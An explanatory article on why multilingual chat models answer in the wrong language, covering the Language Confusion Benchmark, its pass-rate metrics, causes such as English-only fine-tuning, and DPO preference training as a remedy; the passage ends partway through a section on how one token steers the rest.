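# Why Multilingual Chat Models Answer in the Wrong Language, and How Preference Training Can Correct It

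## What does it mean for a chat model to answer in the wrong language?

A multilingual chat model is a program that answers written questions in several languages. Users mostly expect an answer in the language of their question, and they usually get one. But suppose someone asks an Arabic–English model in Arabic how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and it replies with two paragraphs of food-safety advice in English. The advice is correct and the English is fluent, but a user who can't read English can't use it, and even a user who can has to ask again and add "in Arabic" to get an answer in Arabic.

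In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this kind of error "language confusion". The term covers any unintended language in a response, from a single word to the whole text. "Language mismatch" is a narrower term for a response whose main language is not the one the user expects. The rice answer is a mismatch, while a Spanish answer with one Chinese word is confusion without mismatch.

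Users can show which language they expect by naming it or simply by writing in it. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), a paper on steering models back to the right language, counts a failure in either case as confusion. But the user doesn't always decide the response language. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets a business that builds a product on Claude stop users from changing the response language. On such a product, an English answer to an Arabic question can be right. The same document discusses a less clear case, in which the business has asked for formal English only and a user writes in French. The business may have cared about the formality or about the English. If nothing else in the instructions helps, Anthropic suggests that Claude might answer formally in both languages.

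### Four forms of the failure

The clearest case is an answer written entirely in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues give an example from Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. The prompt asked in Japanese for a text of up to 1,000 characters on the effects of rowing exercise. The model wrote the whole article in English, including the title.

A model can also start in the correct language and switch partway. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, was asked in Chinese about the everyday uses of oil. It began a numbered list in Chinese, but switched to German midway through a sentence about frying and roasting in the first item. The next sentence, about salad dressing, was also in German. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar switch by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The question was in English but used the Korean words for artificial intelligence,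 medicine and finance. Mixing languages like this within a sentence or conversation is called code-switching, and bilingual people do it often. GPT-5.1 began with a sentence in English, then continued in Korean, under Korean headings. Whether a partway switch counts as a mismatch depends on how much of the answer is in the wrong language, and here most of it was.

Other answers are in the right language overall but contain stray foreign words or characters. Command R, a model from the company Cohere, wrote a Korean lesson on digital citizenship for primary schools and put the English word "would" in the middle of a Korean sentence. In a Spanish answer about the parts of a news story, the word *epígrafes* came out as *epígraf瓦解*, with two Chinese characters in place of its ending. In a Korean answer, OLMo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced a jumble of Cyrillic and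 Korean letters instead of the word for colonialism. A reader can usually guess the meaning of such answers, but they look broken.

The fourth form occurs only in longer conversations. Suppose a user who has been writing in Hebrew pastes in an English error message and gets a good explanation in Hebrew. The user then asks another question in Hebrew, and the model answers in English. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversations, reports that alternating languages across or within turns often leads models to respond in the wrong language. But evidence on how often models switch to the wrong language between turns is thin, because Marchisio and colleagues and Oh and colleagues tested only single prompts.

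Users mind when a model answers in the wrong language. Oh and colleagues asked six native speakers, three of English and three of Korean, how they would react if a model answered mixed Korean–English questions in the language they did not expect. They rated this "uncomfortable" or "critical" for over 92% of the questions. "Uncomfortable" meant that they would keep the answer but specify the language from then on, and "critical" meant that they would discard the answer and ask again.

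### What does not count

Some answers look like confusion but come from a lack of skill. A model trained on very little Yoruba may answer in English because its Yoruba is too poor to use, and training it to choose Yoruba would only produce bad Yoruba. Poor skill can also make an answer clumsy even when it is in the language the user expected. Oh and colleagues found Korean answers that spelled out the English word "mindfulness" in Korean letters, although Korean has its own word for it.

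A requested translation is the easy case: someone who asks in Arabic for an English cover letter should get English.

Names and loanwords take more judgment, because a good answer can contain them as foreign text. Japanese writers use the abbreviation "AI" in Latin letters, so including it in a Japanese answer is not an error. Marchisio and colleagues use the word "confusion" only for erroneous switches, not for the natural switches of bilingual people. Oh and colleagues likewise let a response repeat names and technical terms from the prompt. The "would" in the Korean lesson is an error, because it is an ordinary English auxiliary verb that doesn't fit Korean grammar.

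Finally, only the answer itself has to be in the expected language. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the product may hide that text from the user. If a model reasons in English or Chinese and then answers in Arabic as expected, there is no mismatch. Researchers study language mixing in reasoning separately, partly because it may help with problem solving.

### From predicting text to answering questions

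To understand why a model that writes good Arabic may still answer in another language, readers need to know roughly how it produces text and how developers train it.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. No separate step chooses the answer's language, which depends on the tokens drawn. Each token changes the probabilities for the next, so the opening strongly affects the language of the rest. In tests by Oh and colleagues, when a question had English grammar and a model began its answer in Korean, the model almost never switched to English.

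*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) studied language switching in Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using text that tends to provoke confusion. It examined the points at which a token from another language was among the candidates for sampling. A foreign token was the most likely candidate at 56.74% of these points, but a token in the right language was nearly always available, ranking among the top three at 99.29% of them.

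Training sets those probabilities in stages. In *Fanar*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe each stage for two Arabic–English models they built in Qatar. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Fanar Star, the smaller model, was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, in a mix that was initially 40% Arabic, 50% English and 10% program code.

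Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't consistently answer questions. For example, Marchisio and colleagues noticed that Cohere's base model often translated a non-English instruction instead of carrying it out.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shapes a model's habits by training it to imitate example answers to prompts. Abbas and colleagues used 3.6 million examples in a first round and 834,000 in a second. They had translated many of the Arabic examples from English, so the model tended to put English names and places into its stories even when the request was in Arabic. Training on another 30,000 examples with more fitting names largely fixed this. The model had presumably seen plenty of Arabic names in pretraining, but it lacked the habit of using them.

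The last major stage is preference training, which shows the model better and worse answers to the same prompt. The Fanar team used about 250,000 pairs of answers to train its models at this stage. Their model sometimes failed to answer in the user's language, and the team found the cause in these data.

### One preference pair, and what DPO does with it

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers. Training should make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Here is a complete, if very short, pair:

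| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | ما هي عاصمة أستراليا؟ | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Chosen answer | عاصمة أستراليا هي كانبرا. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| Rejected answer | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | (the same) |

Both answers are true and differ only in language, which makes this a mismatched-language pair. Most preference data consist of same-language pairs. In this example, both answers would then be in Arabic, and the rejected one might name Sydney or ramble.

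Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model directly on such pairs. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers, but DPO doesn't need one. It normally uses a reference model, a copy of the original model that stays fixed during training.

For each pair, DPO compares the probability the model now gives each answer with the probability the frozen copy gives it. Suppose the copy gives the chosen Arabic answer a probability of 2% and the rejected English answer 4%, and after some training the model gives them 6% and 2%. The Arabic answer's probability has tripled and the English answer's has halved, so the ratio of the first to the second has grown sixfold. DPO adjusts the weights to increase this ratio, but the more it has already grown, the less that pair changes the weights.

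Training measures how the model's probabilities change relative to the frozen copy because a long answer has a low probability under any model, and the comparison cancels out this effect of length. The training signal also weakens as the model moves away from the copy, which makes training less likely to take the model far from its original abilities. How strongly to limit this movement is a practical choice. Abbas and colleagues got their best results by replacing the copy with a fresh one every 40,000 samples, while Oh and colleagues left it out to save memory.

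The answers in a preference pair can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained, or off-policy, meaning taken from anywhere else, such as other models, human writers or public collections. About a fifth of the Fanar pairs were on-policy. To make them, the team ran its own model on each prompt at slightly different sampling temperatures, then had two other models score the answers out of ten. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. A chosen answer needed an average score of at least eight, and a rejected answer had to score between two and six. The off-policy pairs came from three public datasets.

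When preference training is used to correct a model's choice of language, it matters whether the answers come from the model itself, because a rejected answer teaches little if the model would never have written it. Oh and colleagues therefore sampled both answers in each of their pairs from the model, so that both would be answers it might produce. An English answer copied from another system may be in the wrong language without resembling the wrong-language answers that this model gives. On-policy data, which are sampled from the model being trained, also become outdated as the model changes after sampling.

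### Why this is a fault of behaviour

An English answer to an Arabic question shows very little about the model's Arabic. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) notes that researchers who want to compare abilities across languages have nothing to assess in the target language if the model never produces output in it. A poor score could mean that the model's Arabic is poor, or that it can write good Arabic but answered in English.

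The simplest way to test whether a model can write in the language it failed to use is to ask again and name the language. Models usually then comply, and all five that Oh and colleagues tested did so almost without fail, so the first error wasn't caused by an inability to write the language. Qwen3-8B also ranked the correct language's tokens in the top three at nearly every switching point, which a model with no command of that language would be unlikely to do.

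A failed test can mislead, because a model that stays in English even after an explicit request may still be able to write in the requested language. Llama 3 70B Instruct, the model that wrote about rowing, often answered in English when the prompt named another language. But Marchisio and colleagues found that the base version of the same model, from before Meta trained it to chat, kept to Japanese in most of its responses.

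## How is the failure measured, and how often does it happen?

Marchisio and colleagues found the Llama failures with a test they had built, the Language Confusion Benchmark. It has 7,100 prompts in two settings. In the monolingual setting, the prompt is in one of 15 languages and the answer should be in the same language. The languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the cross-lingual setting, the prompt is in English and includes an instruction to answer in one of the other 14, such as "Respond in French". The Arabic question about cooked rice would belong to the monolingual setting, because the user never names a language and the model has to infer it.

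Most of the monolingual prompts are short everyday questions, such as how to look after chopsticks or how the Gini index works. The cross-lingual set also has 99 complex prompts, which have a median length of 159 words and often contain several requests.

To score each response, a program splits it into lines and passes them to fastText, a free tool that predicts the language of a text. A single line in the wrong language fails the whole response. The models could write at most 100 tokens per prompt, so the benchmark misses any language switch after that point.

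The table gives the percentage of responses that passed this line check, averaged over languages.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 |
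| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how fast the monolingual problem could shrink. Llama 3 passed on 100% of English prompts, 21.7% of Arabic prompts and none of the Korean prompts. Llama 3.1, which Meta released about three months later, passed on 98.9% of the Arabic prompts and all of the Korean ones. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because several languages have only 100 monolingual prompts, so one bad response in those languages lowers the score by a percentage point.

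Complex prompts caused far more failures. GPT-4o passed on about 97% of the simpler cross-lingual prompts but only 82.1% of the complex ones, and Command R fell to 39.0%. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted prompts into short, medium and long. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, reanalysed the benchmark and noticed that the datasets with longer prompts tended to show more confusion, but those datasets differ in other ways too. The wording of the language instruction also made a difference. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, and 69% when it was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

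Random sampling introduced stray foreign words much more often than it changed the language of whole lines. Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R on monolingual prompts in six languages with non-Latin scripts and looked for stray English words in the responses that had passed the line check. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, 97.2% of these responses had none. At temperature 1, the figure fell to 86.5% overall and to about 75% for Japanese and Chinese. The pass rate on the monolingual line check changed little, staying between 96.8% and 98.9% across all the sampling settings they tried.

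### What each pass rate counts

The benchmark has three measures. The **line-level pass rate** (LPR), used in the table above, is the share of responses with no line in the wrong language. The **word-level pass rate** (WPR) looks only at responses that pass the line check, and is the share of those with no stray foreign word. The **language confusion pass rate** (LCPR) combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

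$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}$$

The combined rate is useful because the word-level rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in perfect Arabic. Its word-level rate is 100%, because only the Arabic response is checked for word-level errors and it has none. Its line-level rate is 1%, and its combined rate is about 2%.

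Other papers use the same or similar names for different quantities. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that corrects a model at the exact token where it switches language. It also reports a "word pass rate" (WPR) and describes it as matching the earlier definition, but its WPR is the share of all *words* that are in the target language's script, whereas the benchmark's WPR is a share of *responses*. Its "response pass rate" is the share of responses without a single foreign word. The "response-level pass rate" of Oh and colleagues is much more lenient, because it labels each sentence separately and passes a response if the majority of its sentences are in the expected language.

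A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model answers 100 Arabic prompts. Four responses are entirely in English, six have one English line, ten have one English word, and 80 have no English. For the word count, assume that each response has 100 words and each stray English line has ten.

| Measure | What passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Line-level pass rate, Marchisio and colleagues | Responses with every line in Arabic | 90/100 = 90% |
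| Word-level pass rate, Marchisio and colleagues | Of those 90, responses with no stray English word | 80/90 = 88.9% |
| Language confusion pass rate, Marchisio and colleagues | Harmonic mean of the two rates above | 89.4% |
| Word pass rate, Choo and colleagues | Individual words in Arabic script | 9,530/10,000 = 95.3% |
| Response pass rate, Choo and colleagues | Responses with no foreign word at all | 80/100 = 80% |
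| Response-level pass rate, Oh and colleagues | Responses with most sentences in Arabic | 96/100 = 96% |

The same 100 responses can therefore score anywhere from 80% to 96%, depending on the measure. The majority vote suits language mismatch best because it counts only the four English answers as failures. The line-level rate also counts the six answers with one English line, even though an Arabic reader could mostly still use them.

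The two scores from Choo and colleagues apply only if English counts as foreign. They also ran a version of their test that ignores English, because abbreviations and technical terms often appear in English in other languages. Every response in the example passes that version, including the four that are wholly in English. Choo and colleagues also tested four small open models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese before any corrective training. The average response pass rate was 96.68% when they ignored English and 63.27% when they counted it as foreign. Neither figure measures how often a model answered in the wrong language, because answers wholly in English pass under the first rule, and a single English word makes an otherwise good answer fail under the second.

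Two more papers from 2026 use these terms differently. The "response-level" measure in *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) runs fastText once on the whole response and reports errors, so lower is better. *AdaMame* (2026) keeps the original names of the benchmark's three pass rates but applies them to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where a foreign language is not a mismatch.

Some papers also report line-level accuracy, the share of all lines that are in the right language. Comparing it with the line-level pass rate helps to show whether failed responses are mostly in the wrong language or contain only a few wrong lines. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports a pass rate of 36.5% and an accuracy of 39.9% for Llama 3 8B on monolingual prompts. Accuracy would have been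 far higher if most failed responses had contained only one bad line among several good ones, so the small gap suggests that the model's failures were mostly responses written entirely in the wrong language.

### Where language identifiers go wrong

All of these scores depend on a program that recognises languages, and such programs make mistakes, especially on short text. For this reason Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words, so a three-word English heading in an Arabic answer passes the line check. They also removed prompts that call for one-word answers, lists, code, equations or formats such as HTML. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out a lot of what people use chat models for. For example, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model switches to English when a Korean programmer asks for help with a script.

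Foreign names that belong in an answer can cause false alarms, so Marchisio and colleagues dropped questions about American presidents, parks and brands, and removed capitalised words from the English word list their word check uses. That check works only for languages with non-Latin scripts. For Spanish, German and the other Latin-script languages, the program only looks for non-Latin characters. It would catch the Chinese characters in *epígraf瓦解*, but not an English "however" in a Spanish sentence.

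Choo and colleagues' detector identifies wrong-language text only by its script. It skips web addresses, function names, units and capitalised words, then checks whether each remaining character belongs to the target language. They inspected 10,937 flagged words and found nine false alarms. They also put the chance of a missed error at practically zero, but that can be true only of errors in a script the target language doesn't use. A Persian word in an Arabic answer would usually pass, because Persian uses the Arabic alphabet with a few extra letters. A Chinese phrase in a Japanese answer could also pass, because Japanese writing includes Chinese characters.

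Closely related languages are hard to tell apart even for tools that look at whole sentences. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used GlotLID, an identifier that covers many smaller languages, and checked it on reference texts in 201 known languages. GlotLID gave exactly the expected label for 81.4% of the texts, reached no decision on 9.1%, and gave a different label to the rest. Some of these errors are harmless, and a first inspection found about 13 languages where the labels differed only in dialect or script. But under strict matching, a model that wrote flawlessly in all 201 languages could expect to score only about 81%.

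The same problem may affect the Language Confusion Benchmark. Eight of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested passed more than 98% of monolingual prompts on average, and all eight scored lowest on Indonesian, at 92% to 97%. Indonesian is very close to Malay, so some of the failures may be good Indonesian that fastText misidentified as Malay.

### Language confusion entropy

A pass rate shows how many responses failed but not which languages the model used instead. Chen and colleagues proposed a measure called language confusion entropy to capture this. They identify the language of every line (or every word), work out each language's share of the total, and divide the languages into expected and unexpected ones. With $E$ for the expected languages, $U$ for the unexpected ones and $p_i$ for the share of language $i$, the entropy is

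$$H_C = \sum_{i \in E} (1-p_i)\,\log\frac{1}{p_i} \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} p_j\,\log\frac{1}{p_j}$$

The entropy is zero if all the text is in the one expected language. It rises as more of the text appears in unexpected languages, and rises further when that text is spread over more of them. Suppose that 90% of a model's lines are in Arabic, as expected, and 10% are in English. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.24. If the 10% is instead split evenly among five languages, the entropy is about 0.40. A developer might want to know the difference, because repeated switching to English suggests a default language, while switching to many different languages looks more like noise.

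The measure has a serious weakness in the cross-lingual setting, where Chen and colleagues count both the language of the instruction and the requested language as expected. The formula treats the two alike, so if an English prompt asks for German, a model that writes 90% German and 10% English gets the same score as one that writes 10% German and 90% English. Even so, line-level entropy correlated closely with the line-level pass rate across the eight models they compared, with a rank correlation of −0.87 in the cross-lingual setting and −0.72 in the monolingual one. Entropy is a useful supplement that describes the mix of languages, but it can't replace a count of answers in the wrong language.

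### How often do recent models fail?

No model released in 2026 appears to have a public score on the Language Confusion Benchmark. The nearest is in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, which gives a cross-lingual line-level pass rate of 93.0%, with individual languages between 84.2% and 98.2%. Researchers still use the benchmark, but often on small or older models. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, for example, used it in 2026 on six models with at most four billion parameters. Those models' performance on other tasks was not consistently related to how often they confused languages, so good results on ordinary multilingual tests don't rule out the problem.

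Many of those tests couldn't detect wrong-language answers anyway. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that model rankings on two popular ones closely followed rankings on English tests of maths and factual knowledge. One is a set of translated competition maths problems and the other is a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge, so a correct number or option letter earns the mark whatever language the rest of the answer is in. Tests that compare the answer with a fixed text can penalise a wrong-language answer, but they count it as a factual error. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), researchers added an irrelevant foreign sentence to English factual questions. Some models then answered in the foreign language, and exact-match scoring marked a correct answer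 in Hindi as wrong, just like an invented one.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 and the older Llama 4 Maverick. They asked for short stories and language lessons in 203 languages and used GlotLID to identify the language of each result. Most of the texts were in the requested language. But these prompts named the language, so the results don't show whether a model would infer it from the language of the prompt. Their test of longer writing comes closer to measuring this, because it used ordinary requests in the target language, such as one for an email to a former professor. The researchers grouped the 141 languages in this test by how much digital text and data each has. In the best-resourced group, all five models almost always wrote in the language of the prompt. Their results were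 similar in the middle groups but differed more in the two lowest, where Gemini did best. Failures in those two groups may reflect poor command of the language, so they aren't clear cases of a model choosing the wrong one.

Asking models to list the languages they support is no substitute for testing them. Mukherjee and colleagues worded this request 20 ways, and the number of languages Llama 4 Maverick listed ranged from 1 to 183.

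Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT answers in the wrong language over 40 million times a day, based on GPT-4o's score of 96% to 98% on the Language Confusion Benchmark and traffic of more than two billion queries a day. This is probably too high, because the calculation applies a multilingual benchmark's failure rate to all traffic, although much of that traffic is in English, where GPT-4o passed every monolingual prompt. It also counts a response with one wrong line as a response in the wrong language. On the other hand, the benchmark has no multi-turn conversations or prompts that mix languages, and even strong models failed far more often on the mixed-language prompts of Oh and colleagues.

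## Why does a model that can write a language answer in another one?

Translation models showed this failure years before chat models did. A multilingual translation model handles many pairs of languages, and a tag in its input specifies the output language. Nearly all of its training data pairs English with some other language, so it trains on Chinese to English and English to French, but never on Chinese to French. When asked to translate Chinese to French, the model often writes English instead, an error researchers call off-target translation.

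In *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a model on English paired with German, French, Romanian and Chinese, then tested it on the 12 directions that don't involve English. On average, 62.2% of the translations were off-target, meaning in the wrong language, and from Chinese to French the figure was 99.5%. Yet the model had been trained extensively to write French, since its training data included 35.7 million English–French sentence pairs.

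The usual explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. In training, Chinese text always came with an English translation, so the model could learn to always translate Chinese into English and ignore the tag. *LCS* (2024), a paper on how best to use such tags, cites seven earlier studies that attribute the problem to such spurious correlations. Balancing the amount of data across languages doesn't remove the shortcut. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) describes the OPUS-100 dataset as balanced, but every sentence pair in it has English on one side. When Zan and colleagues trained a model on a version of OPUS-100, 93.7% of its translations between language pairs it hadn't been trained on were in the wrong language.

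A weak signal about which language to use can also contribute. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found more off-target translations, meaning output in the wrong language, between languages with more similar vocabularies. Giving the languages more distinct vocabularies cut the off-target rate from 29% to 8% across 90 translation directions. A chat model usually has no target-language tag and has to infer the answer's language from the prompt.

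### What English-heavy pretraining contributes

A base model, which has only been pretrained, mostly stays in the language of the prompt, even though most models are trained on far more English than any other language. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why chat models answer in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues compared four base models with the chat models that Meta and Cohere made from them. The table gives the monolingual line-level pass rate, in percent.

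| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 82.1 | 99.2 |

A base model continues whatever text it is given, and Arabic text usually continues in Arabic. This tendency causes errors when a prompt in English requests an answer in another language. Command R's base version answered only 1.1% of those prompts in the requested language. When given five worked examples in other languages, it did so for 95.0% of the prompts, so it could write the languages once the examples made the task clear.

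English-heavy pretraining therefore doesn't make a model answer Arabic in English by itself, but it does leave a bias that may tip a close decision. To score a possible next token, a model compares its current internal state, a vector $h$, with a stored vector $e_i$ for that token:

$$\text{score}_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. But the score also grows with the length of the stored vector, $\lVert e_i \rVert$, so a token with a long vector has an advantage in every context where it fits at all. *Language Confusion Gate* examined the longest 5% of these vectors in Qwen3-8B. They included 10.74% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.61% of the Latin-script tokens, but only 0.14% of the tokens in all other scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew. In one example of a wrong switch, dividing each token's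 score by the length of that token's vector removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. This bias can't explain why models mix English and Chinese, because both have many long vectors.

The share of English in the training data also affects how a model represents other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) looked at features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to something recognisable, such as a language. As the share of English rose, the overlap between English features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84%.

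### What English-only fine-tuning does

The large drop in the Llama models came after pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Respond in my Language*, reproduced such a drop under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 English instructions and answers, then gave it 70 everyday instructions in each of ten other languages. Only 54.0% of its answers were in the language of the instruction, and the rate had kept falling during training.

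They explained the fall with Bayes' rule. Write $X_{en}$ for an English instruction and $Y_{en}$ for its English answer. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer given the instruction, which equals

$$P(Y_{en} \mid X_{en}) = \frac{P(X_{en} \mid Y_{en})\, P(Y_{en})}{P(X_{en})}$$

Training could raise the left side by raising $P(Y_{en})$, the probability of an English answer whatever the instruction. That would also favour English after a German instruction. Training could also raise the left side harmlessly, by raising $P(X_{en} \mid Y_{en})$, which measures how closely the answer matches its own instruction. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens, so Zhang and colleagues measured it.

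Researchers took instructions in French, German and Swedish and tracked the probability a model gave to two answers to each, one in the same language and one in English. Over five passes of training on English data, the English answer became more and more probable and overtook the other. The researchers averaged over tokens, and a tokenizer splits different languages into pieces of different sizes, so the exact point of crossing means little. The trend is more reliable because the tokenizer stayed the same throughout.

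Their main remedy changes the fine-tuning itself and needs no data in other languages. They take an English instruction from the training set, such as one about time management, and add a request to respond in German. The English answer from the training set is now wrong, and the training penalises it with the loss

$$L = -\log\bigl(1 - P(Y_{en} \mid X_{en}, R_l)\bigr)$$

where $R_l$ is the added request for language $l$. With this penalty, the share of answers in the right language rose from 54.0% to 96.4%. Average scores on translated knowledge tests hardly changed. The method resembles training on mismatched-language pairs in that it makes a wrong-language answer less likely, but it has no chosen answer in the right language.

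Zhang and colleagues got slightly better results from a simpler comparison run, which kept the amount of training the same but made half the examples Chinese. The rate rose to 98.4% across all ten languages, although nine of them still had no examples, so the model evidently didn't need examples in each language. The problem seems to have been that every answer in the original data was in English, much as the translation models saw Chinese only with English translations.

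The base model's tendency to stay in the prompt's language also survives and can be used to correct the chat model. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had tuned mostly on English, answered in the right language only 18.1% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added the base model's score for each candidate token to the chat model's score, the rate rose to 72.6% without retraining.

Pretraining still seems to affect how much damage English-only tuning does. After the same tuning, BLOOM, a model designed for 46 languages, gave 74.6% of its answers in the right language, compared with 54.0% for Llama 2. This is consistent with broader pretraining offering some protection, but the two models differ in many other ways.

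### Separating fine-tuning from preference training

Zhang and colleagues used only SFT. To see what each training stage does, Marchisio and colleagues trained Command R's base model in two ways. The English version had SFT and then preference training, both only in English. The multilingual version had SFT data that was 90% English, then preference data that was half multilingual. All figures are pass rates in percent.

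| Training so far | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English SFT, then English preference training | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference training | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

SFT affected the language of whole lines more than preference training did. English SFT lowered the monolingual rate by 8.4 points, and English preference training lowered it by another 3.5. In the multilingual version, SFT produced nearly all of the improvement, although only a tenth of its data was in languages other than English.

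The averages combine very different results across languages. Arabic fell from 94.9% to 54.1% after English SFT and then stayed there through preference training. Hindi fell at both stages, from 81.0% to 59.6% and then to 46.0%. But Italian rose from 74.0% to 96.0% after English SFT, and Chinese rose from 68.1% to 82.0%. In languages where the model was less likely to switch to English, English SFT may have helped by correcting the base model's tendency to translate instructions.

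The model also learned from English data to obey requests such as "Reply in French", as the last column shows. These prompts are in English, so practice in following English instructions helps directly.

Preference training did harm at the word level in both versions. Marchisio and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the cause is a known side effect of DPO, which can make both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely. If common words lose probability, rare or foreign ones become relatively more likely.

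The experiment used English preference data only after English SFT, so we can't tell from the results whether that data would make English the default in a model that had learned from multilingual SFT to answer in the user's language.

### When a harder question changes the language

Models trained to reason at length before answering can also switch languages because a problem is hard. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight open models maths problems in eight languages, at four levels of difficulty. They told the models to reason and answer in the language of the problem. On Chinese problems, OLMo 3 7B Think gave 77.6% of its answers in Chinese at the easiest level (school maths), but only 13.9% at the next level.

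For some languages, accuracy on maths problems was higher when the model switched to another language. Given the easiest problems in Swahili, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 85.3% of them in Swahili and solved only 4.5%. At the next difficulty level, it answered only 1.6% in Swahili and solved 35.7%. It most likely did better on the harder problems because it had switched to a language in which it reasons well.

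*Language Confusion Gate* argues that rewarding only a correct final result in training would encourage a model to switch languages. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that mixed languages during training. When its developers added a reward for staying in one language, the model's performance fell measurably.

A model can reason in another language and still answer in the right one. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when the problem was in Arabic, but in all eight languages, even at the hardest level, at least 90% of its final answers were in the right language. The three models in the test that don't write out their reasoning first also mostly answered in the right language.

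### How one token can decide the rest

Training explains why a model is biased towards English. To see how that bias produces a particular answer in the wrong language, researchers look at the confusion point, which is the position of the first token in an unintended language. If the whole answer is in English, the confusion point is its first token.

Marchisio and colleagues looked at such points in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts and found nine switches into English among 1,500 tokens. At those points the model had 3.56 candidate tokens to sample from on average, against 1.61 elsewhere, and the probabilities were spread more evenly among them. In one case the English word "called" was only the third most likely candidate but had a 22% chance of being drawn. Nine cases are very few, and unlikely draws can't explain every switch, because in Qwen3-8B, as noted earlier, the wrong-language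 token was the most likely one at more than half of the switching points.

Nie and colleagues tested how much depends on this one token. They used Llama 3 8B, which often answered in English, and a second version that another researcher had fine-tuned on multilingual conversations. The experiment had three steps:

1. Llama 3 8B answers a prompt, and fastText finds the confusion point, if there is one.
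2. The multilingual version supplies the token it would write at that position.
3. That token replaces the wrong one, and Llama 3 8B writes the rest.

Changing a single token raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version itself. Italian improved from 34% to 86%, but Korean only from 23% to 45%. Nearly a third of the answers still failed, so one correct token is often not enough. Because the researchers changed only the token and not the model, this is good causal evidence that a single token can redirect the answers that follow. It doesn't show why the model preferred the wrong token. The researchers also didn't try a different English word, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the new token's language.

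One token has this much influence because all the later ones depend on it, as the formula for the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ shows:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

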